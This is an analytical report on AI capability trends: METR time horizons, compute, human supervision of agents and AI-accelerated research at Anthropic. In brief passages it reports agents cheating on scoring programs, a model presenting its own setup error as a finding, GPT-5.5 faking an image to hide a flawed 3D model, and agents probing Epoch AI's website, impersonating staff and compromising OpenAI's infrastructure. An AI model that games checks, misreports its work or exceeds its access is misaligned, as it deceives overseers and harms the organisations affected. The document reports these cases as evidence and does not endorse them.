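The shortage of long tasks causes the most uncertainty. METR's early 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

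A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. When Alexander Barry of METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Five machine-learning tasks accounted for most of Opus 4.6's drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at problems of this kind.

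The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon, and better results can sometimes shorten it. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks a probability near zero, so a few of them make the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length.

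Barry found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the largest of these corrections applied to Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon would be about 10 hours instead of 16, and its 80% horizon about 8 hours instead of 4. At the fast pace, month-long tasks would then be 14 months away at 50% success and 16 months away at 80%. Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may therefore come from the choice of curve rather than from the models.

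#### Errors in the human times

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

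Such errors affect the growth rate much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. At the fast pace, a factor of 2.3 moves the projected date for reaching a month of work by about four months.

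The same analysis identifies one possible bias that it couldn't test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than they would be for average testers, and true growth has been faster than the chart shows.

#### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the scale in a reanalysis published in October 2026. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks.

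They found that the difficulty of a task for a model rises fairly steadily with the time the task takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Nguyen and Fithian's version was better than METR's at predicting results on new tasks, by all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the 16-hour figure. Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

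They also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published trend almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be a good record of how much models have improved at these tasks, even where the number of minutes it gives for a model is wrong.

The reanalysis is more troubling for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the steady pattern to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, agents could cross that range in a few months. If it rises more steeply, because long tasks depend on skills that short ones don't need, the same improvement in models would lengthen the horizon much less. The projection to 167 hours assumes neither happens.

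#### Cheating and realism

An agent can also pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. Any cheating that reviewers miss inflates the horizon, and it distorts the results most among the longest tasks. Three false passes in a group of 31 tasks would add almost 10 percentage points to a model's success rate. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers have to check a run before METR changes its score. When METR revised the tasks, it also fixed or removed some that were easy to cheat on. These precautions reduce the problem, but METR can't know how many cheats its reviewers have missed.

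Witkin makes a broader complaint in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks don't resemble real jobs, and argues that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. The tasks need no cooperation with other people, rarely involve scarce resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's group of human testers too small and too biased.

METR agrees with much of this and lists most of these differences itself. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a test program. It says an eight-hour horizon was never supposed to mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it gives no way to convert a horizon into a prediction about real work.

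METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons. In some fields, a time horizon has little meaning because how long a task takes people doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found this for questions about videos, and another study that found it for a broad range of office tasks.

### How much of the growth comes from compute

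A time horizon can grow because developers use more compute or because they use it better. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that time horizons and compute both historically grew by a factor of three to four a year.

If that link is causal, slower growth in compute would lengthen the doubling time. Suppose growth in the logarithm of the horizon is proportional to growth in the logarithm of compute, and compute growth falls from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing. The horizon would then grow at 57% of its former pace:

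| Doubling time before the slowdown | Doubling time after | From 16 hours to a month, without slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.3 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 7 months | 12.3 months | 24 months | 42 months |

The assumption is reasonable if developers need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. But two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to move together whether or not one causes the other. The number of AI researchers and spending on data also grew over those years.

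The link between time horizons and training compute has also weakened. Horizons began growing about tenfold a year from 2024, but growth in training compute did not speed up to match. The forum post attributes the change to reinforcement learning. As Ord also argued, developers could multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning without adding much to the total only while it was a small part of training. The post therefore predicts that the doubling time for horizons will return to seven months during 2026 or 2027.

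With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the horizon doubles almost seven times in two years, instead of three and a half times under the old trend. On this account, growth would then return to its old pace, but models would keep a horizon about ten times longer than the old trend would have given them, equivalent to a head start of two years.

The account fits the speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. One reader of the post also thought that growth in the 80% horizons had already slowed, since they rose quickly up to OpenAI's o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier rate of growth.

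The November update gives little sign of the slowdown, since METR still measures a doubling time of 3.6 months. But that rate is a trend across many models, so it may not reflect a recent change. Between February and September 2026, the best horizon rose from 12 hours to roughly 40, doubling every four months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon in February was 20 hours, which is well within METR's interval, the doubling took seven months. The data aren't yet sufficient to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

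By the time reinforcement learning stops growing so fast, developers may also have found another way to make fast progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's recent acceleration, ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, and attributed most of it to the company's use of AI in its own research.

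## How much human direction real work still needs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program scores most of the results. In real work, somebody has to write the instructions, notice when the agent goes wrong and decide whether the result is good enough to use. During 2026, agents took over a lot of step-by-step work and ran for days at a time. But people still chose nearly all the goals, and how much of the work they had to check depended largely on whether a program could check it instead.

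### Long projects with few people

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes in Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated the program into Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many of those memory mistakes.

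Sumner decided to use Rust, translate everything at once, and keep the new code as close as possible to the old. Sumner also spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust, read the resulting guides, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the fixes. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work in the files they shared, so Sumner had Claude rewrite their instructions to forbid the commands responsible. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When one turned up, Sumner changed the procedure that had produced the faulty code instead of correcting the code by hand.

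Bun's test suite did most of the checking. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same ones worked on both versions. On one operating system, they make nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

Even so, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. That was too few for some real projects. The team has fixed all 19 faults.

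Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. If 64 agents ran around the clock for 11 days, they worked nearly 17,000 hours, more than the engineers would have, so the speed came from running many agents at once. The tokens would have cost only about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner has an interest in the project's success because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the translation.

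Google is using agents for similar work, including more than 800,000 lines of Rust for the core of its Fuchsia operating system. According to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*, such rewrites go through automatic and manual audits before Google uses them.

In an Epoch AI test of agents working without human help, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to build a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing. The tokens cost $251. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the agent was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast as a person.

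An AI agent can run for weeks without being reliable. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. An attempt at one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600, according to Stewart. When the benchmark appeared in June, the best-performing model, Opus 4.7, solved only 56% of the tasks.

For Bun, Google's rewrites and MirrorCode, an existing program defines the right answer, an advantage that most work lacks. People had already done much of the directing years earlier, when they decided what the program should do.

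### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Agents do worse when no such standard exists. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They scored each result against the criteria they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

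Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so they weren't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer as a result. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to suspect the setup.

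*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a trial in which none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These trials cover one small organisation, whose staff have firm ideas about what good work looks like. A pass-or-fail standard can also hide progress, since a model could improve from 65% to 90% and still get the same result. But passing can change how work gets done. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

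The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In less than eight months, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so somebody has already decided what the client needs.

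### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. For its September report, it used an AI system to judge from records of this work whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. In its November update, OpenAI found that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

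The rate varied widely with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, gives some of these figures:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
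| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents did well at watching and explaining, and worst at building systems that other work depends on. This seems to conflict with the claim that programming suits agents best. An engineer writing new code to serve a model may not have the working program to copy or the complete set of tests that Bun's agents had.

The rates may be too high or too low. AI judges can miss faults, and work that agents appear to have finished sometimes needs substantial correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. But researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

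Google released similar figures with its model Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data imply to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

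Naam compares these times with projections that use the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's trend. The projections are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly misrepresent what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

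Part of the gap comes from how the two sides count time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten would reduce them to about 3-fold and 4-fold. *AI 2027* had also warned that times on benchmarks and in real work might differ greatly.

A constant gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend, agents would make up a 33-fold shortfall in about 18 months. Naam's more serious objection is that real-world progress is slower, and whether he is right depends on the success rate.

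OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Suppose the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. Fitting METR's curve through their success rates gives:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

At 50% success, task length doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's trends. At 80%, it hardly grew. All these lengths except October's 50% figure are outside the range of the two groups, the 80% figures furthest, so they are only a rough guide. But they agree with Naam's finding that task length at 80% success grew slowly between June and October.

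Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of tasks a company can safely leave to an agent. The evidence that agents are improving more slowly in real work is weaker, because it depends on setting a high success rate as the standard and because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. But an 80% success rate is a more useful standard than 50% for predicting how much supervision people can give up, because somebody has to check everything done by an agent that fails half the time.

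Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests also makes the agents look more independent than they are. It is fair in a comparison with benchmarks, which have clear instructions, but clarifying ambiguous requests is part of directing an agent.

### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covered sessions up to January 2026, found that experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. OpenAI's newer data, from the six months before its September report, cover harder work. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The count doesn't show how much they helped, since an intervention might be a one-line clarification or the idea that made the task succeed.

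People now supervise several agents at a time. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent a full eight hours supervising those nearly 46 hours of work could give each hour about ten minutes' attention.

Each hour of an agent's work therefore gets much less supervision than before, but the researcher may still spend as much of the day supervising. When agents get cheaper and better, people can finish the same work with less effort or start more projects, and people at OpenAI have clearly started more.

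Supervising well also takes knowledge of the subject. One Useful Thing describes a study of Claude Code users in which software engineers were about as successful at coding tasks as people in other professions. Users who knew more about the field they were working in did better and got more useful output from each prompt.

Anthropic tracks the same shift with a scale of automation. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that, by the company's count, Claude led less than 1% of its research and development work in February and 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it carries it from start to finish under supervision, so the 26% is not a measure of unsupervised work.

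People have handed over much less of the work of choosing goals. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text its agents produced, but this is weak evidence because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. Its interviews with researchers are stronger evidence. Those who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another still trusted their own judgement about which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this advantage would last.

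### Why direction falls more slowly than task length rises

#### Unstated context

Employees know things that nobody writes into a request, such as what the client disliked last time or which of two spreadsheets is out of date. An agent has to find this information or ask for it. The AA-Briefcase benchmark tests this with simulated projects that would take several weeks, and scatters the relevant facts across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

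A new employee also lacks context at first but picks it up over time. Epoch AI tested whether models do the same by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. In July, Stewart reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. Until models do, people have to keep supplying the same background, or write it down where agents can find it, as Sumner did with the porting guides.

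#### Errors that build up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure spoils the whole task, an agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*:

| Success rate per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

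An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about 150 attempts, on average, to complete a 500-step task alone. Now suppose a person checks the work every 50 steps, catches every error and sends faulty sections back. Each section succeeds 61% of the time, so the agent would finish all ten after about 17 section attempts, with one check per attempt. Those checks make the task practical, which helps explain why people intervene so often in long tasks that succeed.

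In practice, agents notice and repair many of their own mistakes, and some mistakes do no harm. If an agent working at 99% per step caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of finishing 500 steps would rise from 0.7% to 61%. Bun used tests and reviewing agents to catch errors. An agent that misunderstands the goal at the start is harder to correct, because it may carry out every later step perfectly and find nothing wrong.

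#### Costly checking

An agent saves time only if checking its work takes less time than its successes save. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, checking the agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person starts again from scratch if the attempt has failed. At the 35% success rate that OpenAI found for tasks of this length, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours and saves only 18%. If checking takes 2.1 hours, the saving disappears. At 80% success and one hour of checking, the person spends an average of 2.2 hours and saves 63%. Failed attempts often contain something useful, so real savings may be larger.

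Using another AI system to check the work doesn't yet solve the problem. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in professional software and inspect it, which is the kind of work agents are worst at.

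#### Responsibility

Even with better agents, somebody still has to answer for the result. Sumner decided when to merge the new Bun, and OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that longer autonomous runs won't by themselves persuade companies to hand over control. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues more broadly that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because real-world use depends on more than capability.

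Companies could still choose to supervise less as they gain experience, especially where mistakes have minor consequences. But more capable agents can also do more damage. In October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

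## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, which could make progress depend less on new chips. Better models do more of the research, which yields better algorithms, which in turn make better models. OpenAI has explicitly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher. Recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems building their successors with no human help.

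The loop would not have to run very fast to replace growth in compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess. Effective compute then grows 50-fold a year. If physical compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to grow 50-fold a year to maintain that rate, which is only 1.7 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. But the new methods would have to work without larger training runs.

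### When the loop speeds up

Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done so far). This total has to keep growing because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do research twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work at twice the speed, so it takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long.

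If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this many months each:

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 34 | 96 | 272 | 768 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 3.6 | 12 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips, while if it is below 1, progress continues but slows. The acceleration can't last forever, because software efficiency must have some limit, and *r* would fall as developers approached it.

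Forethought's central estimate of *r* is about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, the lowest and highest values in the table. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Forethought concluded that fully automating AI research would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

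The range is wide because researchers calculate *r* from two uncertain numbers, how fast efficiency has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Ho's 80% interval for efficiency improvement, 2 to 50 times a year, equals 1 to 5.6 doublings a year. Even if researchers knew the growth in effort exactly, that interval would leave *r* uncertain by a factor of 5.6.

### METR's study of Anthropic

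The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models.

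They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be measurement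 error.

Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times from data that excluded the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

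#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that none of these explains why it lasted.

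People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

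In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's past research had also shown that people judge such effects badly.

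#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that criticism but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. That reason is plausible, but secrecy also protects the company's commercial interests.

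METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for this acceleration. It is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration,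 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much faster the researchers are

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to argue that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its study.

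If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from efficiency. When compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to improve 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to multiply labour by about 10.

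Cotra compares this to a researcher who gets ten days for every day that passes outside, with time to read, think and write ten times as much. This is different from having ten researchers in place of one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration, and in the spring described even a fourfold increase as very unlikely.

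| What has sped up | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 | METR's measurement |
| Improvement in methods | 2–3 | Cotra's calculation |
| Researchers' labour, when the acceleration began | 4–9 | Cotra's calculation |
| Researchers' labour now | About 10 | Cotra's guess |
| Staff productivity | About 12 | Slack polls |

Cotra finds it striking that the last two figures are so close. But the polls are weak evidence, and the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. At the tenfold baseline, the calculation also implies that efficiency is now improving about 500-fold a year. Either methods are improving that fast, or points on the index have become easier to gain, for instance because reinforcement learning works so well on tasks with checkable answers. If points have become easier to gain, researchers would not have needed ten times the labour.

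#### Evidence from code

Epoch AI took a more direct measurement in July 2026, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would need to make each accepted change by 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier.

But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently, and a longer change isn't necessarily a more valuable one. The language models doing the judging can also be wrong.

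Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR still considers the figure informative. He calculates that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

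*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autonomous coding agents brought the total increase in commits (saved sets of changes) to 180%, but the increase in finished software was much smaller. Research has a similar gap, because someone still has to run the experiment the code was written for and interpret the result.

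### Whether compute limits the loop

Faster researchers may end up waiting for chips. If a laboratory has enough compute for 20 experiments a week and its team can already suggest 100, doubling the team's labour would add little.

Economists who take the strong version of this view expect the slower-growing input to set the pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that METR's study rules that version out, because progress roughly doubled when research labour accelerated but growth in compute did not. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.

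Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the premise. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but developers also use compute for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

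software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To make software progress 3.5 times faster with labour alone, a company would need almost ten times as much labour. If it also increased research compute, it would need only 3.5 times as much of each. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

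The argument works only if research compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but steady growth at that rate would help explain the old pace, not the doubling. METR's public report doesn't provide the figures needed to check whether growth sped up. The split between compute and AI help also depends on what counts as a cause, because without AI help Anthropic would have had less reason to give its researchers more compute.

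Tadepalli's version would weaken Davidson's case against the strong bottleneck view. It would also mean governments could slow the loop by restricting research compute.

The same formula raises the threshold for *r*. The table above assumes that twice as much AI labour makes research twice as fast. If research compute stays fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.55, twice the labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Unless Forethought's estimates already allow for this effect, its central estimate of 1.2 is too low for progress to accelerate, but the upper part of its range is high enough.

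Better researchers can also get more from each experiment. They can catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and find tests that work on small models. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

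### Training time, scale and parallel work

A developer must train a model that uses new ideas before those ideas can help build the next one. If each generation takes three months to train, a company can complete only four in a row in a year, however quickly its agents work. Developers can shorten the cycle by using smaller training runs or by improving an existing model with reinforcement learning. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let them train an equally capable model in about a tenth of the time, but they would be using the gain for speed instead of a better model. Anthropic's three unreleased models show that new versions can already follow one another within weeks, though their training may have overlapped.

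Some methods also help only in large models, and much of the Transformer's advantage seems to have appeared only at that scale. If the loop depends on such methods, it would slow down without larger training runs. Davidson considers this possible but sees METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck as some evidence against it.

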